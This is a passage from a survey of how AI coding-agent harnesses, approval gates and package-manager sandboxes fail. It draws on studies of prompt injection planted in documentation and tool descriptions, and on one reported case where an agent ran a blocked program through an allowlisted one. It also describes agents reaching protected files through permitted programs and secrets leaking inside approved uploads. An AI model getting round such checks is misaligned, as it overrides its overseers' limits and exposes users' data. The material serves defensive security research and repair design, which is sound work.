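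Codex's Auto mode replaces the user with a reviewing model called the Guardian, whose permissions Codex labels read-only. The Guardian can reach 134 of the 599 outcomes by itself. Of these, 104 are reads, and 27 change something other than an ordinary file, such as the state of a running shell. In one of those 27, the Guardian undid uncommitted changes in a database over a connection that was already open. The other three involve login records and operations that need administrator rights. The read-only label was accurate in the ordinary file tests, but it describes only what the Guardian may do to files and doesn't mean that a database is protected.

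### What the two numbers leave out

Both numbers have to be read together. Gemini CLI's Plan mode has few outcomes left to restrain, and the agent can reach most of those alone. Its m is therefore lower than Default mode's, 1.092 against 1.857, which on its own would make Plan mode look less restrained.

Every outcome also has the same weight, so reading a harmless file counts as much as replacing a company's running software. Chen and colleagues treat this as a convention for comparison and give a way to apply other weights. Their results cover particular versions of the three products and a list of outcomes they chose.

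If they missed a route, v is too low, because an outcome they marked unreachable may be reachable. An outcome may also need fewer participants than they thought. But the average m could rise or fall, since a newly reachable outcome might need two participants and raise the average.

The method's largest omission is the quality of review. It counts a required reviewer as a full participant whether the reviewer reads each request carefully or approves everything. Chen and colleagues supplied the approvals themselves and checked only whether the outcome could then happen, though they acknowledge that people accept most permission prompts. So m measures whether a second decision is required, but an experiment with attacks is needed to measure how much protection that decision provides.

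### How settings affect attacks and useful work

Before running their experiment in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 coding agent harnesses for ten kinds of security mechanism, which gave 400 combinations to check. They confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 and absent in 83, and couldn't determine the other 112. Of the 205 confirmed mechanisms, 109 are off until the user turns them on. For closed-source products, they couldn't determine 69 of 130 combinations, so users of those products often have no way to find out either.

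They then tested six harnesses: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Qwen Code and gptme. Each ran coding tasks from a set of 23 with a mechanism turned on and, where the product allowed it, turned off. All 2,500 trials used the model GLM-5.2 as the agent.

The user's request was always legitimate. Zhu and colleagues placed the attacks in material the agent would come across while working, such as documentation, tool descriptions and web records, and presented them as routine steps. In one task, maintenance notes described emptying a job queue as necessary for a repair. The agent could finish every task without these steps.

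Separate programs checked the files, databases and server records after each trial. *Utility* is the share of checks on the user's task that passed, and *attack success* is the share of checks on the attacker's goals that came out in the attacker's favor. A trial can have several checks of each kind, so an attack success of 50% doesn't mean the attacker succeeded in half the trials.

| Setting | Harnesses compared | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Utility, off | Utility, on |
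|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 6 | 29.2% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 95.4% |
| Command allowlist | 6 | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 4 | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Project trust | 5 | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100% | 80% |

For project trust, "on" means that Zhu and colleagues marked the project as untrusted. The denylist blocks the commands it lists and allows all others.

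**Automatic approval.** Removing the approver let nearly every attack through. This suggests that requiring a second decision often prevents harm, even though a similar change in Codex, from Ask to Full Access, barely affects v as measured in AuthorityLens. Requiring approval also blocks useful work, and how much depends on the approver, which in these trials was a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, instead of a person. With approval required, no attacks on Qwen Code succeeded, but it passed only half of its task checks. Gemini CLI passed 94.6% of its task checks, with an attack success rate of 3.3%.

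The table isn't a fair comparison of command allowlists and denylists, because each mechanism had its own two tasks and its own attacks, and the attacks in the denylist tasks succeeded less often to begin with. The better results for denylists therefore aren't good evidence against the principle of fail-safe defaults. A denylist does well when it contains the commands that the attack needs. gptme isn't in the comparison because users can't turn off its built-in denylist. Even with that denylist, 40% of the attack checks succeeded against gptme, the same rate as against Claude Code with its denylist turned off.

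Attack success with the allowlist on also varied widely between harnesses, from 18.3% in Qwen Code and 23.3% in Claude Code to 80% in Codex CLI and 95% in gptme.

The denylist increased utility because it stopped the attack from spoiling the user's work. In one task, the attack got the agent to copy a secret signing key into a report, which made the report invalid. Blocking the copy protected the key and kept the report valid.

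Marking the project as untrusted reduced attack success from 75.8% to 50.4% across four of the five harnesses, with no loss of utility. The fifth, Gemini CLI, refused to start in all 40 of those trials, so it scored zero on both measures and accounted for the entire one-fifth drop in overall utility. Attack success rates in the other four ended up within two percentage points of one another, presumably because the same attacks remained in each. Some of those attacks asked the agent to download and run outside code, which it can do without any project configuration taking effect.

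### Limits on where an agent may write

In the same experiment, Zhu and colleagues tested settings that restrict the folders an agent may write to, using attacks in which a helper program wrote or deleted files outside those folders. The restriction cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex CLI and from 90% to zero in gptme. Attack success stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code and barely changed in Qwen Code.

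They don't explain the difference, but Li and colleagues' tests suggest one explanation: a restriction built into a file tool doesn't affect programs the agent starts from the shell. Codex CLI's restriction was its sandbox, which also applies to the shell.

Zhu and colleagues also tested stricter limits, which closed more routes to attackers but also blocked legitimate work. Read-only modes cut attack success from 8.3% to 0.8%, but utility fell from 69.8% to 35.8%, mostly because the tasks required lasting changes to files. Blocking the network cut attack success from 57.1% to 0.8% and utility from 90.9% to 66.4%. In one of the network tasks, Claude Code needed a package registry to install a dependency, but the installation also sent data to the attacker, so blocking the network prevented both the installation and the leak.

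The number of trials makes these percentages look more certain than they are. The 360 attack checks behind each figure for allowlists come from two tasks, repeated ten times in six harnesses. Zhu and colleagues designed the attacks and fixed them in advance, so an attacker who knew which setting was on might do better. A different model might also follow planted instructions more or less often. The researchers chose the six harnesses from those with open source code and nearly all the mechanisms, so the results may not apply to closed products. Comparisons within one harness are more reliable because only the setting changed.

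### Permitted programs that do forbidden work

In one allowlist trial, the planted material described an unauthorized checking program as a required part of the task. Qwen Code's allowlist blocked the program, but the agent finished the legitimate checks and then ran it through a program that was on the list. All six checks on the user's task passed, and so did all three on the attacker's goals. In another trial with the same setting, the agent completed the task without the unauthorized program, so running it had not helped the user.

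By the always-refusing test, this was a wrong verdict, because the harness checked the name of the permitted program and not what that program would run. As with Bun, the answer changes if the check in question is the one that refused the unauthorized program, because the agent then reached the same result by a path that check didn't cover.

Adding to a list of forbidden actions doesn't necessarily stop an agent from reaching the same result another way. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes an attempt to hide part of a research program's source code from a coding agent that still had to build the program. The researchers revised one list of forbidden actions for five weeks, and one revision added 30 rules, although the list only had to protect two paths on the disk. The harness's permission rules and its sandbox both covered two routes to the hidden files, but neither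 covered five others, which went through the build system, an MCP server, a hook, the compiler and the version-control program. In each of those five, the agent caused a permitted program to run, and that program could read the hidden files.

The compiler is the hardest of the five to deal with, because the build fails unless the compiler can read the protected files. Removing the tool, as Gemini CLI does, would stop the agent from doing its job. The researchers needed a rule about what the compiler could pass on to the agent, but the harness only supported rules about which programs could run and which files they could open.

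### Approved destinations and unapproved contents

A permission for a network address has the same weakness as a permission for a tool. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) gave an agent small tasks, some of which required uploading a status report to an approved service. The attacks planted instructions for the agent to include a secret from the project in what it sent. A rule that checks only the destination approves the upload with or without the secret.

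Singh and Srinivasa measured what arrived at the server instead of relying on the controls' own logs. They compared several arrangements in two sets of runs, one of 110 and one of 300:

- With a sandbox that blocked the network, they observed no harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in the first set and 12 of 24 in the second, because it couldn't upload anything.
- With a separate program outside the sandbox sending the approved requests, the uploads worked again, and secrets arrived along with them.
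- With an additional check for lines copied from the project's secret files, all the harmless runs succeeded, but two attacks in the larger set got through by sending the secret in a slightly different form.

In the last arrangement, the check ran and gave the wrong answer. In the one before it, nothing checked the contents at all.

Singh and Srinivasa then tried the opposite approach and defined exactly what a report could contain. In 12 runs, this rule stopped both attacks but rejected two harmless reports with unusual formatting. A version that ignored formatting differences accepted the harmless reports and still stopped both attacks, though they tested it in only four runs. All the experiments used one local model and tasks they wrote, so the results can't show how well such a rule would hold up against a determined attacker. The rule also works only because status reports have a predictable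 form. A developer could not easily write the same kind of rule for shell commands, because it would have to permit most of what she wants the agent to do.

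## Why the paths were missed and which repairs close them

Developers missed most of the paths in these cases for one or more of five reasons:

- **One stage:** the check ran at only one stage of the work.
- **Name only:** the check compared a name or address and ignored where the item came from or what it contained.
- **Helper's settings:** a helper program, such as Git, read settings that the project controlled.
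- **Acted early:** the program acted before it reached the check.
- **Self-granted:** the project or agent under the check could grant itself permission.

| Case | One stage | Name only | Helper's settings | Acted early | Self-granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pnpm's allowlist missed the fetch phase | Yes | | | | |
| Vim ran stored commands outside its restricted mode | Yes | | | | |
| Cursor kept an approval after a server's command changed | Yes | Yes | | | |
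| Bun trusted packages by name | | Yes | | | |
| pnpm and vlt recorded only a tarball's address | | Yes | | | |
| Claude Code believed a worktree's claim to be a trusted folder | | Yes | | | |
| npm let a Git dependency choose the Git program | | | Yes | | |
| Scanners missed commands in `binding.gyp` | | | Yes | | |
| Visual Studio Code ran Git in untrusted folders | | | Yes | Yes | |
| Claude Code ran Git and Yarn at startup | | | Yes | Yes | |
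| Claude Code sent the API key to a project's server | | | | Yes | |
| Claude Code let a project approve its own MCP servers | | | | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code let a project skip the trust dialog | | | | Yes | Yes |
| Copilot could turn off its own prompts | | | | | Yes |
| Cursor's agent could create its own MCP file | | | | | Yes |
| Claude Code's hooks ran without the shell prompt | | | | | |
| OpenCode's Plan mode kept the shell | | | | | |

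The table leaves out Cargo, which has no check, and checks that misread their input, such as Go's allowlist of compiler options.

Five cases each have two causes, and a repair for one can leave the other in place. For example, Claude Code made MCP servers wait for its trust dialog, but a project's own settings could still approve them. Cursor's repair dealt with both causes by prompting the user again whenever a server's entry changes.

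The last two cases have none of the five causes. Their developers guarded one feature and left another feature with the same effect unguarded, as in the Tarn example.

A reviewer could have found pnpm's mistake in pnpm's own code by comparing its two phases, but needed to know Git's settings to find Visual Studio Code's. The easiest way to find early actions is to record what a program does before its first prompt, as Sonar did with Visual Studio Code and Claude Code.

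### Repairs to a route, a setting or a feature

Patching the reported route can be enough when the action already goes through the check. Bun only had to compare a package's source as well as its name, which protected every name on its default list. A patch can also be enough when there are few other routes. pnpm ran dependencies' scripts in two phases, so its developers could check both. Patches work badly when the route runs through the settings of a helper program such as Git, which has many settings, any of which might start another program. After Anthropic delayed `git status`, Sonar found another route through `git log`.

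Making every project-controlled action wait for consent addresses the cases where a program acted before the user had consented. It also closes unreported startup routes, as long as all startup work waits. It can't help in headless mode, where nobody is present to consent, or when an agent edits configuration in a folder that the user was right to trust.

A program can stop a project from granting itself permissions by ignoring the settings that grant them when they appear in the project's files. Hegelich and colleagues state the principle for AI models, "intelligence may propose actions, but it must never define its own authority," and it also suits a stranger's project. Claude Code now ignores `bypassPermissions` in project files, and Git ignores `safe.directory` in a repository's own configuration. But a program can apply this rule only to its own settings, not to those of a helper program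 such as Git. The rule also fails if an agent can write to the user's own settings file, as Copilot once could.

Disabling a feature by default, as npm 12 did with Git dependencies, closes the unguarded path regardless of why it was missed. Removing the shell from OpenCode's Plan mode would also close most of the routes around its permission checks. The protection lasts only until someone needs the feature and turns it back on.

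### Enforcing the limit where the effect occurs

A program has to make a request to the operating system's kernel to start another process, write a file or open a connection. A sandbox that applies its limits to those requests also covers paths that nobody has listed.

Hegelich and colleagues compared several ways of deciding which agent actions to block. Matching text patterns stopped 43.9% of their test attacks. A second AI model stopped all of them but also refused 98.3% of legitimate actions. Their own checks on files, processes and connections stopped 93.9% of the attacks and refused no legitimate actions. The 93.9% was measured before they used the test results to correct the checks. The second model was small, and the researchers built both the tests and their own checks, so the comparison probably makes their approach look better than it is.

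Some package managers have confined build code in this way for years. opam, the package manager for the OCaml language, lets every package run build commands but sandboxes them. On Linux, it starts each command through bubblewrap, a program that gives a process a restricted view of the machine. A build command can write only to its own build folder and `/tmp`, and it can't use the network. An install command can also write to the OCaml installation it is adding to. On a Mac, opam uses Apple's `sandbox-exec` similarly.

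Under these rules, the command in the Phantom Gyp attack would still have run, but it could not have uploaded the credentials it found. But opam's sandbox covers only build, install and remove commands, and an installed program runs with the user's ordinary rights. Since version 2.2.0, the sandbox has made every directory available read-only, so a build can probably read the user's files. It could then hide a secret in the program it is building, which could send the secret out when the user runs it.

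Swift Package Manager, which builds projects in Apple's Swift language, sandboxes a package's manifest, which is itself a Swift program, and any plugins. By default, a plugin can't use the network and can write only to a temporary folder. A plugin that the user runs as a command can request more access and give a reason. The user can approve the request at a prompt or, in an automated build, with a command-line option. Plugins that run as part of a build can't request more access.

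Nix and Guix, two package managers for Linux, run each build as a user with few rights and give it its own view of the machine's files, processes and network. Most builds have no network connection, but some have to download source code. They do this through *fixed-output derivations*, build steps whose authors declare the hash of the result in advance. These steps may use the network because the package manager checks the result against that hash.

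### How sandboxes fail

The exception for downloads helped attackers break this isolation. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-27297 Detail*, a fixed-output derivation on Linux could pass an open file to another program on the machine through a Unix domain socket, a channel between local programs. These sockets had names outside the file system, so restricting a build's files didn't block them. Linux separates such sockets by network instead, and fixed-output derivations shared the machine's network.

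Lix, a fork of Nix that had the same vulnerability, describes an attack with two malicious build steps:

1. The first step produces the expected file, sends the second step a handle that allows writing to it, and exits.
2. Lix computes the file's hash and finds that it is correct.
3. The second step uses the handle to overwrite the file.

Later builds use the altered file as if it were the one Lix had checked. Lix's example is a backdoor added to the source code of Bash, a widely used command shell. The sandbox had left a route open to another process, and the hash check ran before the last write. Debian's *CVE-2024-27297* lists a fix for Guix and a follow-up to that fix.

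Nix's repair introduced a more serious vulnerability, CVE-2026-39860. NVD's *CVE-2026-39860 Detail* explains that the repaired version made a temporary copy of a build's output, but put it where the build could write. As MITRE's *CVE-2026-39860* (2026) describes, a malicious build could place a symbolic link there to any file on the machine. The Nix process outside the sandbox would then follow the link and overwrite that file with the build's output.

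On a machine with several users, that process typically runs as root, the administrator account. According to NixOS's *Nix security advisory*, anyone allowed to submit builds, which by default is every user, could therefore write files as root. A privileged program outside the sandbox acted on the build's behalf, so the build never had to leave the sandbox. Anderson described the same problem in 1972. Nix's developers fixed the vulnerability in version 2.34.5 and in six older version series.

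Portage, the package manager of the Linux distribution Gentoo, has a weaker kind of sandbox. It loads a library into the programs that a build starts, and the library checks their requests to write files. A statically linked program bypasses the check because it contains its own copies of the standard functions and doesn't load the library. Any program can also bypass it by making requests directly to the kernel. Portage's sandbox is still useful against accidents, such as a build script with a wrong folder name.

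Some features called sandboxes are not meant as protection. Dune, a build system for OCaml, runs build actions in a separate folder to expose dependencies a developer forgot to declare. Its documentation warns that the sandbox is not a security feature, because the actions keep all of Dune's permissions and can use the network.

A real sandbox may also be unavailable. Bike4Mind, an AI product with a sandbox for its agent's commands, runs those commands unsandboxed if the necessary program isn't installed. It shows a warning, but a user who turned the sandbox on may assume it works. Refusing to run the commands would be safer.

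### What happens when a developer forgets a tool

Companies that build their own agents often start from a framework, a library that runs the agent's steps and can pause for approval. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested what these pauses prevent in six open-source frameworks, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In the five that can ask for approval before an action, the pause stopped only the branch of work that had requested it. If another branch was due to run in the same step, its action took effect while the user was still deciding, so a rejection came too late to stop it.

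Khan generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled alongside an approval request ran during the pause for approval, while none of the 694 that came later or depended on the approval did.

Khan then ran four AI models on three tasks chosen because they tend to make models group a harmless lookup with a tool call that needs approval. Three of the models did this without any attack, and in 215 of the 1,200 runs an action took effect during a pause. The combination may be much rarer in ordinary work. On customer-service tasks from an independent benchmark, it appeared in none of the 71 groups of tool calls that needed approval.

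Whether this is a fault depends on what the approval is supposed to control. A framework's developers could say that the approval guards only one branch, but someone who rejects a refund expects the refund not to happen. Khan calls this a mismatch between what the controls imply and what they do, and leaves it to the maintainers to decide whether it is a bug.

Khan's repair is a separate program called SoundGate. The developer puts a wrapper around each tool. The wrapper submits each action to SoundGate and performs it only if SoundGate releases it. SoundGate holds an action until the user decides, and it refuses rejected actions, repeats and anything from a cancelled run. When Khan sent the actions from the same 1,200 runs through SoundGate, none took effect during a pause. The wrapper was 22 lines of Python, and the frameworks' code didn't have to change.

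Khan also used formal proofs to verify SoundGate's decision logic, but the proofs don't cover a tool that never submits its actions. If a developer forgets to wrap one, that tool *fails open*, which means that its actions run without any check or warning. Khan compares several ways to prevent this:

| Method | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around each tool | Tools the developer wrapped | Tools the developer forgot |
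| Scanner that reads the code | Direct calls to known tools | Calls chosen at run time, and other people's code |
| Isolated network that reaches only SoundGate | All network traffic from the process | Files, local sockets and shared memory |
| Kernel filter on outgoing connections | Connections and messages to other addresses | Files, local sockets and shared memory |
| Kernel filter on other system calls | File writes, local sockets and shared memory | Anything the developer leaves out of the filter |

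With either network restriction, a tool that the developer forgot to wrap *fails closed*. Its first attempt to contact an outside server produces an error such as "Network is unreachable". The developer sees a broken feature and can wrap the tool. Khan ran the five Python frameworks in an isolated network, and the kernel refused the unwrapped connection in every one. In a separate test, an unwrapped tool could write a file, open a local socket and create shared memory until Khan turned on the system-call filter, which blocked all three.

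Isolating a tool from the network also stops it from reaching a payment service, even after SoundGate has released the payment, so a program outside the isolated network has to send the request. Khan's isolated tests didn't depend on outside services, so they didn't test this step. Singh and Srinivasa used such a program, and secrets went out with the approved uploads. A complete design would therefore have to check what the outside program sends.

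### Reporting which paths a gate covers

When users read that file changes require approval, they can't tell whether this includes changes made through the shell or an MCP server. In *Metis*, Yu (2026) argues that a permission gate should report which paths to an effect it covers. Metis is Yu's own agent runtime, the program that carries out a model's tool calls. It sends calls to built-in, plugin and MCP tools through one gate, in both interactive and headless use.

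Yu tested the gate on five routes: the built-in writing tool, the shell, an alias for a tool, an MCP server, and an MCP server loaded by a plugin. The test used one permitted and one forbidden change for each route, and the gate decided correctly all ten times. But Yu checked only the gate's decisions and didn't carry out any of the changes, so the test can't show whether some route reaches the effect without consulting the gate. Yu lists a test with real changes as future work. Metis also relies on tools to declare accurately what they do.

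Metis has a rule that should prevent actions from running during a pause, as Khan found they could. When a model requests several actions together, Metis settles every approval before starting any of the actions. An action that didn't need approval would still run afterwards, even if the user had rejected another action in the group.

### An audit of an invented harness

Plover is an invented coding agent that shows a trust dialog at startup and prompts the user before running each shell command from the model. A project can change Plover's behavior through its `plover.toml` file.

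Plover's developers want to find every place where Plover starts a process, writes a file or sends data. They search its source code for functions that do these things. They then run Plover on a test project and record its requests to the kernel, because searching Plover's source can't reveal a program that Git starts. From each place, they trace back to anything the project can influence, including text that might persuade the model to act.

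| Place in Plover | Effect | What a project can influence | Current check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's shell tool | Starts a process | Text the model reads | Prompt | Nothing |
| Branch name shown at startup | Starts Git | The repository's Git settings | None | Wait for the trust dialog |
| Formatter run after each edit | Starts a process | The `formatter` command | Trust dialog | Ask again if the command changes |
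| Tool servers | Start processes | Their commands and `approve_servers` | Prompt, unless the project sets `approve_servers` | Ignore `approve_servers` in project files |
| File-editing tool | Writes a file | Text the model reads | None inside the project | Prompt before changing `plover.toml` |
| Session log | Writes a file | The `log_folder` location | None | Ignore `log_folder` in project files |
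| Request to the model | Sends data and the API key | The `server` address | None before the trust dialog | Wait for the dialog and ignore `server` in project files |
| Check for a new version | Sends Plover's version number | Nothing | None | Nothing |

Six of the eight places need a repair. The version check has no permission check, but it doesn't need one because the project can't influence it.

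The table also shows how two places can combine. The agent could use the file-editing tool to change the `formatter` command, which Plover would then run after the next edit. A prompt before changes to `plover.toml` would stop this route. Asking again when the formatter command changes would also stop it, even if a collaborator or another program had made the change.

The developers then write a regression test for each repair. Most of the tests refuse permission and look for the effect:

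- **Branch name:** the test repository's Git settings name a harmless program that creates a marker file. The test refuses to trust the folder and checks that the marker doesn't exist.
- **Formatter:** the test approves one formatter, replaces it with another and edits a file. The new formatter must not run without approval.
- **Tool servers:** the project turns on `approve_servers` and defines a server that creates a marker. The prompt must still appear, and the marker must not exist if the test refuses.
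- **File-editing tool:** a script takes the model's place and tries to change `plover.toml`. The file must stay the same after the test refuses.
- **Session log:** the project sets `log_folder` to a location outside its own folder, and no file may appear there.
- **Request to the model:** the project sets `server` to the address of a recording program. The program must not receive anything, even after the test trusts the folder.

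Each test also needs a version in which the effect is allowed and does happen. Otherwise, a mistake in the test project could prevent the effect and look like a working check. For `server`, the developers can put the same address in the user's own settings and confirm that the recording program receives the request. Khan took a similar precaution, confirming that the machine could block a write at all before testing limits on file writes.

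These tests don't cover a ninth place that somebody adds next year. The developers could make all of Plover's code use one shared function for each kind of effect, and have the build fail if any other code calls the kernel directly. Like Khan's scanner, this build check would miss some calls, so they should also compare a new recording with the table before each release. If they published the table, users would have the kind of report that Yu wants.

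### What the repairs cost

Waiting for consent is usually the least disruptive repair, because it only delays some work until the user decides. Refusing project settings disrupts teams more, since they can no longer share those settings through the project. Removing a feature breaks the projects that depend on it, as happened to some JSR users with npm 12.

Permission checks can improve without adding many prompts. Two of Plover's six repairs add a prompt, one for a changed formatter and the other for edits to `plover.toml`. A third restores a prompt that the project could skip, and the other three add none.

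Sandboxes have less obvious drawbacks. In *Opam's use of bwrap*, Ian could use bubblewrap only by turning on a Linux feature that lets ordinary users create isolated environments or by letting bubblewrap itself run as root. He liked neither option, and someone on the forum replied with the command that turns off opam's sandbox. BuildStream, a build tool that sandboxes its builds, warns that creating a sandbox can require special privileges, which is itself a safety concern.

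Blocking the network is difficult when one program both downloads packages and runs their code. sboxd's *Network Security* explains that npm needs a connection to download packages, but install scripts can use that connection to send out the user's secrets. A developer could download with scripts turned off and then build without a network. But before npm's repair, the Git attack that Koi found would still have had a connection, because it ran during the download even with scripts off.

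Developers can start with a looser sandbox to avoid breaking builds. Rattler-Build's *Experimental sandbox* describes an optional sandbox for this package-building tool. It blocks network access and prevents writing outside the build folders, but lets a build read every file. The developers plan to turn the sandbox on by default and tighten it later. Until it is on by default, it protects only the people who choose to use it.
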